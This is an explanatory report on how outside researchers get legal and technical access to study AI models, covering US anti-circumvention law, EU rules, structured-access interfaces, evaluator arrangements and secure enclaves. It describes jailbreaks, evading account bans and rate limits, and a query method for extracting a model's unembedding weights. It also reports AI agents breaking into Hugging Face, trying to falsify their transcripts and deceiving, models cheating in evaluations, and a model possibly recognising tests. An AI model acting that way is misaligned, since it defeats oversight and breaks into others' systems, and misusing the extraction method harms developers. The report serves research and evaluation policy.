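Yet the terms probably do little to stop such copying. People who open thousands of accounts under false names have already decided to ignore the contract, and developers stop them by detecting and blocking their traffic. Honest researchers are more likely to read the terms and obey them. Longpre and colleagues point out that well-meaning people therefore hold back from studying weaknesses that malicious users exploit anyway. They propose that developers voluntarily commit to a safe harbor for such research.

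A safe harbor could still forbid distillation, but it would need some way to tell researchers from impostors. A university email address is not enough, because fraudsters also exploit educational accounts. Developers could approve projects in advance, but then they would be choosing who may look for faults in their products.

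## Does anti-circumvention law apply to research on AI models?

Copyright law adds a restriction that does not depend on any contract. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. In 2024 AI researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption. The Office refused, largely because it thought their methods did not break any lock. Its reasoning is useful to people who study a model through prompts, but much less useful to someone who wants to decrypt a model's weights.

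### What counts as breaking a lock

The statute covers any "technological measure" that "effectively controls access to a work". A measure does this if, in normal operation, it requires information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Passwords and encryption are standard examples. Circumventing a measure means decrypting or descrambling the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

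A person can violate Section 1201 by breaking a digital lock without intending to infringe copyright. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner does not have to connect the circumvention to any infringement. The Federal Circuit had required such a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), but the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts in California. Someone who violates Section 1201 can owe $200 to $2,500 for each act, even if the owner proves no loss. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for financial gain.

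Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into the law. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years, on the recommendation of the head of the Copyright Office, the Register of Copyrights. The exceptions closest to AI research are narrow:

| Exception | What it allows | Does it cover research into how a model works? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (permanent) | Breaking the lock on a lawfully obtained program to make another program compatible with it | Only if compatibility is the sole aim |
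| Encryption research (permanent) | Studying flaws in the encryption of a lawfully obtained work, after trying to get permission | No, because the research concerns the model and not its encryption |
| Security testing (permanent) | Testing a computer for security flaws with its owner's or operator's permission | Only for security flaws |
| Good-faith security research (temporary) | Looking for security flaws on a lawfully acquired device, or with the operator's permission | Only for security flaws |

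According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), petitioners for a temporary exemption must show that Section 1201 will more likely than not hamper lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. An exemption only covers bypassing access controls. Separate bans on distributing circumvention tools still apply, so a successful petitioner may be unable to give other scientists the software they need to repeat an experiment.

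### The 2024 petition

Jonathan Weiss made the request because he wanted researchers to be able to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's recommendation, records that Weiss proposed no legal wording and did not attend the hearings. Others made most of the case, among them the companies HackerOne and OpenPolicy, a group of academics that included Shayne Longpre, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security and AI researchers.

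These supporters widened the request to include "trustworthiness" research, meaning good-faith tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. They argued that the existing exemption for security research might not cover such work.

Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council described a typical case at a hearing in April 2024 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). A researcher tests an AI system for discrimination by using prompts that manipulate it, and the operator suspends the researcher's account. The researcher then opens another with a new email address, credit card and IP address, although the terms allow only one account per person. Geiger counted this as circumventing the suspension.

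The opponents were trade groups for films, music, news, video games and apps, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected that nobody had identified a digital lock that the researchers would break. David Taylor, who represented the DVD licensing body, said the only way he knew to circumvent a password was to guess until one worked, which the researchers had not proposed to do. Steven Englund, for the entertainment groups, warned that the wording could also cover video games with AI features and the log-in systems of Spotify and Netflix. Morgan Reed of the App Association pointed out that a company cannot tell an unannounced tester from a malicious hacker. Geiger replied that companies could still suspend accounts.

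The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported an exemption for good-faith research on harmful outputs and agreed that the existing one might be too narrow. Senator Mark Warner urged the Office to consider extending it to safety flaws, including bias. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) summarises an August meeting at which supporters cited an open letter from more than 350 people as evidence that researchers feared legal action. As a fallback, they asked the Office to state explicitly if filters, rate limits and account bans were not locks in the legal sense.

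### Why the Copyright Office refused

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress followed her advice. Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but the supporters also had to show that Section 1201 was obstructing it. She concluded that the obstacle was the platforms' terms of service and their enforcement of them. Even with an exemption, a developer could still close a researcher's account.

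Perlmutter considered only models that people use over the internet, because the supporters had given no example of Section 1201 hindering research on a downloaded model or a device. She then examined three kinds of barrier.

A log-in system is an access control, and hacking into one could violate Section 1201. However, a banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with valid credentials. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.

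**Rate limits** cap the number of requests a user can send in a given time. Users do not have to supply anything to get past them; they only have to slow down. Some researchers use software that spaces out their requests, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do this. Perlmutter thought, on the limited evidence available, that switching between internet addresses was probably not circumvention either.

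Developers use filters, hidden instructions and safety training to stop a model from producing harmful text. These safeguards don't control access to the model, because they let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts. The Office found no evidence that a system processes prompts written to defeat the safeguards, known as jailbreaks, differently from other prompts. It also doubted that fine-tuning (further training) that weakens a model's safety training counts as circumvention, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

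The Office also found no project that anyone had abandoned because of Section 1201. One team had cut short its jailbreak tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but the team blamed rate limits and the risk of suspension. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, had opened two more accounts and finished the project. Perlmutter did not require evidence of threatened lawsuits, but thought the lack of any concrete example mattered when a Section 1201 claim looked so weak.

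The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits, but not about every jailbreak. Unlike her, it thought that a researcher circumvents a lock by using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt that the model was trained to withhold.

NTIA also asked the Office to read the existing security exemption to cover some research on biased outputs. Perlmutter declined, partly because that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and people who test a hosted chatbot in violation of its terms have neither. She would have had "significant reservations" about exempting research on other people's servers, where unauthorised use could impose large computing costs. She also worried that an unnecessary exemption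 would imply that the same conduct was illegal without one.

### A partial win for researchers

Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, called the reasons for the refusal good news. The Office had met the fallback request by saying that Section 1201 does not cover three common techniques: using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around rate limits. Researchers threatened with legal action under Section 1201 over these techniques can now cite the Office's analysis.

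In one respect this is better than an exemption, which would have expired after three years and covered only research that met its conditions. But the analysis does not bind the courts, and Perlmutter limited it to the evidence before her. It does not affect other laws, so a researcher who opens a new account after a ban could still violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Geiger and Chopra also warn that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security.

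### Locked internals

One complaint in the 2024 proceeding directly concerned model internals. The academics objected that developers had stopped returning logits that researchers could previously obtain. Perlmutter attributed this to the platforms being closed. An exemption would not have helped, because when a server does not send the logits, the researcher has no access control to circumvent, and Section 1201 does not require the developer to send them. By the same reasoning, someone who infers a model's width from the answers to ordinary API queries is probably not circumventing anything, even if the terms of service forbid it.

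If a manufacturer stores an encrypted model on its phones and a phone's owner extracts the key to study the weights, this is probably circumvention, provided the weights are a copyrighted work. The statute expressly includes decrypting a work without the copyright owner's authority. Perlmutter's points about valid log-ins and ordinary prompts would not help the phone's owner. The temporary exemption could protect the phone's owner if the aim was to find a security flaw, but not if it was to learn how the model does arithmetic.

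Another temporary exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities unlock e-books for large-scale computer analysis. According to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), the Copyright Office confirmed in October 2026 that this includes compiling training data for AI models. But the exemption for written works excludes computer programs. A university laboratory that may unlock a lawfully acquired novel to train a model might therefore still break the law by unlocking someone else's model to see how it works.

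Section 1201 can also apply to a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. A university that breaks into an enclave to extract a developer's weights could violate Section 1201 even if it owns the machine, which would give the developer an additional legal claim against it. Running an experiment that the developer has approved is not circumvention, because the researcher has authority from the owner of the weights, so Section 1201 is little obstacle to such research.

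### Whether weights are copyrighted works

Section 1201 protects a digital lock only if the lock guards a copyrighted work. In 2024 the Copyright Office noted that it was legally unsettled whether generative AI models qualify as copyrighted works. It also doubted that customers of a hosted service ever access the model itself, since other programs may pass messages between them and the model.

The main argument against copyright in weights is that no person writes them. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work must have a human author "in the first instance", according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). In that case, the owner of a picture had named a machine as its only author. Engineers choose a model's architecture, training data and training method, but software then sets billions of weights through small automatic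 adjustments. No engineer chooses the value of a particular weight, so a developer could make only a weak comparison between its engineers and the editor of an anthology, who can hold copyright in the selection of texts that others wrote.

Even if weights have no copyright, researchers may not be free to decrypt them. An encrypted file on a phone may also contain ordinary software that people wrote. Decrypting the file gives access to that software too, and the developer could sue over it. Trade secret law could therefore allow an American phone owner to reverse engineer the weights while Section 1201 forbids the owner to decrypt them.

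### The next American proceeding

The Copyright Office opened its next round on June 9, 2026, and stopped accepting petitions on August 24 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted them into ten classes. None of the six classes that Gayed lists is for AI research. They cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two uses of video games. The Office intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption in its current form.

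Supporters of the proposed exemptions must file their first comments by December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In 2024 Perlmutter invited AI researchers to return with evidence that Section 1201 was hampering them. A scientist who owns a device with an encrypted model and has dropped a planned experiment on it because of the law could supply the kind of evidence that was missing then.

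### Technical locks in the European Union

The European Union has separate rules for locks on computer programs and on other works, so it matters there too whether weights count as a program. For other works, the 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to prohibit people from circumventing effective technical measures when they know, or should know, that they are doing so. The milder 2009 Software Directive requires action against people who distribute tools made solely to break the locks on programs, or who possess such tools for commercial purposes, but it does not require a ban on breaking the locks.

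The 2001 Directive's introductory notes add that its rules should not stop people from breaking a lock when they must do so to exercise their rights to study or decompile a program. A European phone owner is therefore in a better position if weights count as a program, but the benefit is limited because those rights may not cover a full analysis of the weights.

Manufacturers can also argue that the stricter rules apply to a product that combines software with other content. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied the 2001 Directive to video games because they contain images and sound as well as code. But the Court held that the law protects only locks that prevent acts requiring the copyright owner's permission, and that the protection must be proportionate. A researcher could cite these limits to challenge a lock that mainly prevents study.

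If weights are protected as a database or some other non-program work, researchers could rely on the 2019 Directive on copyright in the digital single market. It lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it. The directive defines such mining broadly, as automated analysis that generates information, and training a probe on a model's weights arguably qualifies. Contracts cannot remove this right, and member states must ensure that technical locks do not prevent its use. But researchers normally have to ask the copyright owner or the authorities for a way past a lock, whereas an American exemption lets them break it themselves.

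Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a European Commission consultation in October, calls for a mandatory EU-wide research exception that contracts and technical locks could not override. The exception would also cover partnerships between public institutions and companies. It could settle much of the uncertainty about encrypted models on people's own devices, but it would not give researchers access to models that stay on developers' servers.

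## What access do developers give outsiders, and on what terms?

Researchers can study a closed model's internals without receiving its weights if the developer lets them run experiments on its own servers. This form of structured access is technically feasible, and the European Union now encourages it. But developers mostly give special access to a few invited organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. These organisations apparently see text and documents but not activations.

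### From uploaded tools to research interfaces

The idea of structured access comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which starts from the point that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer that publishes the weights gives away both. If it instead offers the model through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, it provides only the tool and can set rules, watch for violations and withdraw access later.

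Shevlane's main concern was misuse, but he also suggested two ways to open private models to interpretability research. In one, an outsider uploads an analysis program, and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results. In the other, approved researchers get deeper access through the interface and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. He did not specify how deep this access would go, for example whether researchers could study individual neurons or only the activations of whole layers.

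Uploading a program suits a researcher who already knows what to measure. It is awkward for exploratory work, where each experiment depends on the last result, because the developer may have to review a new program every time.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access different kinds of research need. Tests of what models can do mostly required only sending prompts and reading answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research was among the fields that needed the most access, often requiring researchers to read and change a model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that only the most capable models show, because they could not get suitable access.

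Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. These would return logits, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, and offer families of related models with more information about each. The proposal would have helped many outsiders, but its core features did not include activations or gradients, so it would not have helped someone who wanted to train a probe on a closed model. The researchers they interviewed disagreed about how soon interpretability would produce reliable tests. Bucknall and Trager thought access to sensitive internals might become more important if such tests arrived.

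### How an interface can return activations and keep the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, already gives researchers remote access to internals. It hosts open-weight models on shared machines. Researchers use them through NNsight, a free library for the programming language Python. An experiment runs as follows:

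1. The researcher writes a short program that supplies a prompt, names a point in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 16, and states what to do there.
2. NNsight sends the program to NDIF's servers.
3. A server runs the model on the prompt. When the calculation reaches the named point, the server copies or changes the activations as instructed.
4. The model finishes its calculation, and the server returns the values that the researcher asked to save.

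A researcher testing a steering method, for instance, can change the activations at layer 16, save the final logits, and compare them with the logits from an unaltered run. In a model with a width of 4,096, a 100-token prompt produces 409,600 activations at one layer. A researcher using a probe can download all of them, or send the probe with the program and get back a single score.

A developer could build a similar interface for a closed model, but NDIF's experience is not evidence that this would be safe. NDIF mainly saves researchers the cost of hardware. Anyone can download the weights of its open models elsewhere, so users have no reason to steal them through the interface.

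An interface that accepts changes and returns full results could leak weights quickly. Suppose a researcher replaces the final activations with a 1 followed by zeros. The logits that come back are then the first column of the unembedding matrix *W*:

*W*·(1, 0, 0, …, 0) = first column of *W*

Moving the 1 to the next position gives the second column. For a model with LLaMA 7B's width, 4,096 requests would reveal the whole matrix, and the same method works on other weight matrices that the interface exposes in this way. Blocking such unusual inputs would not prevent this, because the researcher could add the 1 to ordinary activations and subtract the output those activations produce without it.

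The developer would therefore have to limit what the server returns. It could return probe scores and summary statistics but not full lists of logits, cap the number of requests, and log them. Researchers could still run many experiments, including training a probe if the training also took place on the server. They might not be able to run others, such as a detailed trace of how one layer feeds the next.

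### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, mentions outside access to internals. The Code is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that declines, as Meta did that month, must show this in another way. The part on outside testing is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

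A developer that has signed the Code must get qualified independent evaluators to test each model for serious risks before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searches properly and finds nobody suitable. The evaluators must receive "adequate" access. This includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, logits, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

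After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators have several protections:

- The developer must publish the criteria it uses to judge their applications.
- It may not train its models on their tests without permission.
- It may not take legal or technical action against them for testing or publishing, as long as they follow set rules.
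- It may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would make the risk materially worse.

Together, these provisions work poorly for interpretability research. The Code mentions activations and gradients only in its rules for testing before release, but it limits delays to publication only in its rules for access after release. An evaluator who examines activations before release must agree to protect the company's confidential information, and the Code sets no deadline after which the evaluator may publish.

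The access is also meant for assessing large-scale risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Research on whether a model hides its abilities during tests fits that purpose, but research on how a model does arithmetic probably does not. The Code mentions support for scientific study with academics, but only as one example of how a developer might monitor a released model.

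### What counts as appropriate access

The Code defines "appropriate" measures as those suitable and necessary for dealing with the risk, whether they are "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". It does not say which kinds of access fall under which heading. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed an answer in January 2026. They surveyed public reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models, then defined three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

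| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training or without safety training, filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, filter scores | Adds the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
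| 3 | Adds all activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues regard level 1 as the minimum under the Code and suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models. They think developers could offer level 2 now. They would use level 3 when a model is much more capable than its predecessors and a release decision depends on the tests, or when technical tools can protect the weights.

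The mapping describes current practice reasonably well, but it is weaker as a reading of what the Code requires. The Code lists activations and gradients alongside logits and written reasoning, with the same qualification, "as appropriate". It does not reserve activations and gradients for experimental arrangements. A regulator could therefore decide that a particular test needs activations even if no developer has yet provided them. Charnock and colleagues accept that people may read the Code differently.

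The Code defines "best practice" as whatever developers of such models accept as the best way to deal with the risk, so if every developer withholds activations, withholding them can become best practice. The "state of the art" is a better basis for asking for more access because it also takes account of research, and published experiments on open-weight models already use internals to look for hidden behaviour.

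### What evaluators have received

In known cases, developers have often given outsiders less than even the first level of access, especially in the time allowed for evaluation. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had a week at most to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. With so little time, testers can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

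Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rates might be low partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. The model's activations could have provided another kind of evidence, since Anthropic's researchers have used them to estimate how often Claude suspects a test. More time for ordinary prompting might not have resolved this, because the model might have recognised the additional tests too.

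METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 relied on the model's written reasoning and on information from OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results might be misleading and, as Charnock and colleagues note, attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR received more than an ordinary customer does, but the checklist and the attestation were reliable only if OpenAI answered accurately.

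OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation more access to the safeguards around their models. The companies let the two bodies test several versions of the filters that screen prompts and answers, and shared filter scores, design details and known weaknesses. This helped the two bodies find ways past the filters. But a filter's score shows how the filter rated a prompt, not why the model behind it would have given a dangerous answer.

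None of these arrangements gives outsiders white-box access. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model. Their finding relies on public information, so an evaluator may have used them confidentially, but other researchers could not build on work they did not know about.

Developers gave outsiders more time and more documents in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes how two researchers worked at OpenAI for three weeks with access to its code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen employees. This was mainly what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. It covered the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, not the internals of the agents' models.

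### The terms of the August 2026 investigation

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is an exception to the usual confidentiality, because OpenAI let the investigators publish the main terms. The three investigators were Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

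OpenAI controlled the investigation's time and scope. It first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments. It defined the relevant period as July 7 to 13, and the agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, but none of the seven questions covered how training had produced it.

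OpenAI also decided which models the investigators could use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. The Code might not have helped, because its rules on outside evaluators mostly concern models that developers have released or are about to release.

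The terms gave OpenAI considerable control over what the investigators could publish. According to Redwood Research, the investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their account. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which the investigators did not see before it came out.

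Wijk and colleagues state at the front of their report that, apart from the places they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement was a useful protection for the investigators, and it lets readers judge how much the redactions matter. It doesn't show what the investigators would have found if they had asked an eighth question or looked at another week.

Money was a smaller problem. Greenblatt (2026) states that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They did use OpenAI's models to read the transcripts at OpenAI's expense, which METR estimated would have cost a customer about $400,000. Free access does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent, and the Code itself requires it after release. Here, however, it also affected the method, because the investigators had too little time to read everything themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models,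 one of which had played a minor part in the attack. In one instance, the AI's summary omitted that an agent had been plainly deceptive.

### Does access by invitation compromise independence?

Some readers of the August report argued that it should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite its authors again. Even without a threat, an evaluator that wants access to the next model may choose a milder word or leave out a question that the company is likely to refuse.

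The August investigation met the financial condition for independence but not the one about control, because OpenAI limited the questions and could remove material from the publication. The Code similarly requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and to reach their conclusions free from its control.

But invited researchers can still publish findings that reflect badly on a developer. Wijk and colleagues did so with OpenAI, reporting the agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts. An organisation such as METR would also lose much of its influence if people stopped believing its reports. The harder problem is that outsiders can assess only the reports that are published. Developers need not disclose which researchers or proposals they rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers they admit are typical of those who asked.

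Developers have good reasons to be selective. An evaluator with a version of the model without safety training could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who learns how to defeat the filters could leak the method. An evaluator who works for several companies may accidentally carry one company's ideas to another. The risks are serious enough that RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce of experts from AI companies, evaluators and the security industry to study them, as its *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* explains.

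Outside research also takes up employees' time, because someone has to set up accounts, check what information leaves the company and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a month of testing can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in that time that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. They suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with evaluators, and use accounts that expire automatically and give each evaluator access only to what the work requires.

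These reasons support checking who researchers are and limiting what they can take away, but they are much weaker grounds for choosing the researchers' questions or editing their conclusions. Reading the activations at layer 16 carries about the same risk of copying whether the researcher is studying flattery or political bias. A developer can fairly object to a project designed to find ways around its safeguards, or ask for a delay before publication, but it has no comparable security reason to reject a project because the findings might embarrass it.

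Under several proposals, a company that admitted outside researchers would not control their research. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They would let a company correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. If the public version had to omit sensitive details, the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would still receive the full report. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions, although those outsiders do not normally publish research.

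The Code's rules for access after release are similar. Published criteria make it harder for a developer to reject applicants arbitrarily, and the limit on delays prevents it from withholding a result indefinitely. But the developer still writes the criteria and judges the applications, and the rules provide no appeal to an independent body.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives developers too much power. He replied that governments could require a minimum level of access for outside interpretability researchers, or that independent bodies could set the standards. He also suggested a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may do what with each one. A university researcher whom OpenAI had refused could then apply to an organisation with no commercial interest in the decision. However, developers would have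 to trust its security as much as their own, because it would hold their models' weights.

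## Can researchers study a model in a secure environment without being able to copy it?

When researchers run experiments on a developer's servers, the developer can read their prompts, and the researchers have to trust that it used the right model. If the developer gave them the weights, it would have to trust them not to make copies. A secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read, reduces how much the two sides must trust each other. The developer sends in the model, the researchers send in their tests, and only agreed results come out. In 2026 outside evaluators used an enclave to test one of Google's Gemini models with secret prompts. They studied only the model's answers, and research on activations is much harder to do in an enclave.

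### How an enclave works

Normally, whoever operates a cloud computer can read everything on it, and could even run a different program from the one the customer asked for. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave guards against both:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key stays inside the hardware, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.
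2. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. Engineers call this step measurement.
3. The chip puts the hashes in a report and signs it with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed report is the attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
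4. Each side requests a report containing a random number that it has chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It then compares the hashes with those it expects.
5. To find out which software a hash stands for, either side can compile the published source code itself, or ask someone it trusts to do so. This works only if compiling the same code always produces exactly the same file, which engineers call a reproducible build.
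6. Each side releases its data to the enclave only after these checks succeed, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code.
7. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

An enclave doesn't protect the data if the approved software itself sends it elsewhere. Remote log-ins are therefore switched off, outgoing messages are blocked or tightly limited, and each side reads the other's code before approving it.

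This is awkward when the code is also secret, for example because it shows a model's architecture. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send anything out of the enclave.

### Whom the two sides must still trust

Both sides still depend on the companies that make the chips. The lowest layers of a processor's software are secret, so only Intel or AMD can check them. The protection fails if the manufacturer's keys leak, or if the manufacturer and the cloud operator conspire. *Double Blind Evals* points out that these layers are identical for every user, so a cloud operator cannot alter them to target one user.

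A valid attestation shows which model processed which input, but not that the result is fair or correct. Bicakci (2026) stresses this limit in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which proposes enclaves for AI systems that help score grant applications. Researchers also need to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. They can check this by comparing hashes of the weights, but only if they have a reliable hash of the public model. Otherwise, a developer could supply a better-behaved version.

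Enclaves can also be broken. Security researchers have recovered secrets from earlier ones by measuring side effects such as timing, and by causing errors in the chips. Others have recently published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's current designs, though these attacks generally require access to the machine.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as serious. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on encrypted WhatsApp messages, and hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm found 28 problems, eight of them severe. For instance, the system loaded some settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have added malicious code without changing the attestation. The attestations also lacked a fresh random number, so someone who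 broke into one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits found no fundamental flaw in the idea of enclaves, but expects other systems to contain similar mistakes.

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that the technology is not enough on its own to secure an entire system. The paper advises users to adopt it only when the expected benefits exceed the development costs.

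A single successful attack could permanently expose a model's weights, so the developer has good reason to insist that the enclave run in its own data centre, where outsiders cannot touch the hardware. The researchers then bear more of the risk, because their secret prompts sit on a machine the developer controls.

### The 2024 test with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early test by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The test used no secret material. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

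A researcher first wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, which had the right format but invented contents. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it on the real versions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and the other 96% of the time went on people reaching agreement.

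The test also let the researcher see the model's whole architecture. This did not matter for GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but revealing the architecture is one of a closed developer's main worries.

Academics then tried larger models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave, so that people could verify which model had produced the scores. But Llama's weights are also public, so the test put no secret weights at risk.

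### The 2026 tests with Gemini

Google put one of its closed models into an enclave in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the project in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and *Double Blind Evals* sets out the technical details. The main aim was to keep test questions secret. Questions sent to a developer's servers may end up in the training data, and the next model may then score well because it was trained on them.

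The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Two organisations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

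*Double Blind Evals* does not report the scores or the number of prompts, so it supports conclusions about the method but not about Gemini. Staff of Google, OpenMined and the evaluating organisations wrote the paper, and they openly describe the gaps in the protection. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary operations, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Google told AVERI about these limits in advance, and AVERI accepted them.

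The evaluators also had to rely on Google when they checked the enclave. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system's builds because these require private signing keys.

These gaps matter more for the prompts than for the weights. Gemini's weights never left Google's cloud, while the evaluators sent secret prompts to machines that Google ran, and relied partly on Google's assurance about the software those machines were running. Their prompts were still better protected than those of an ordinary API customer, which the developer can read.

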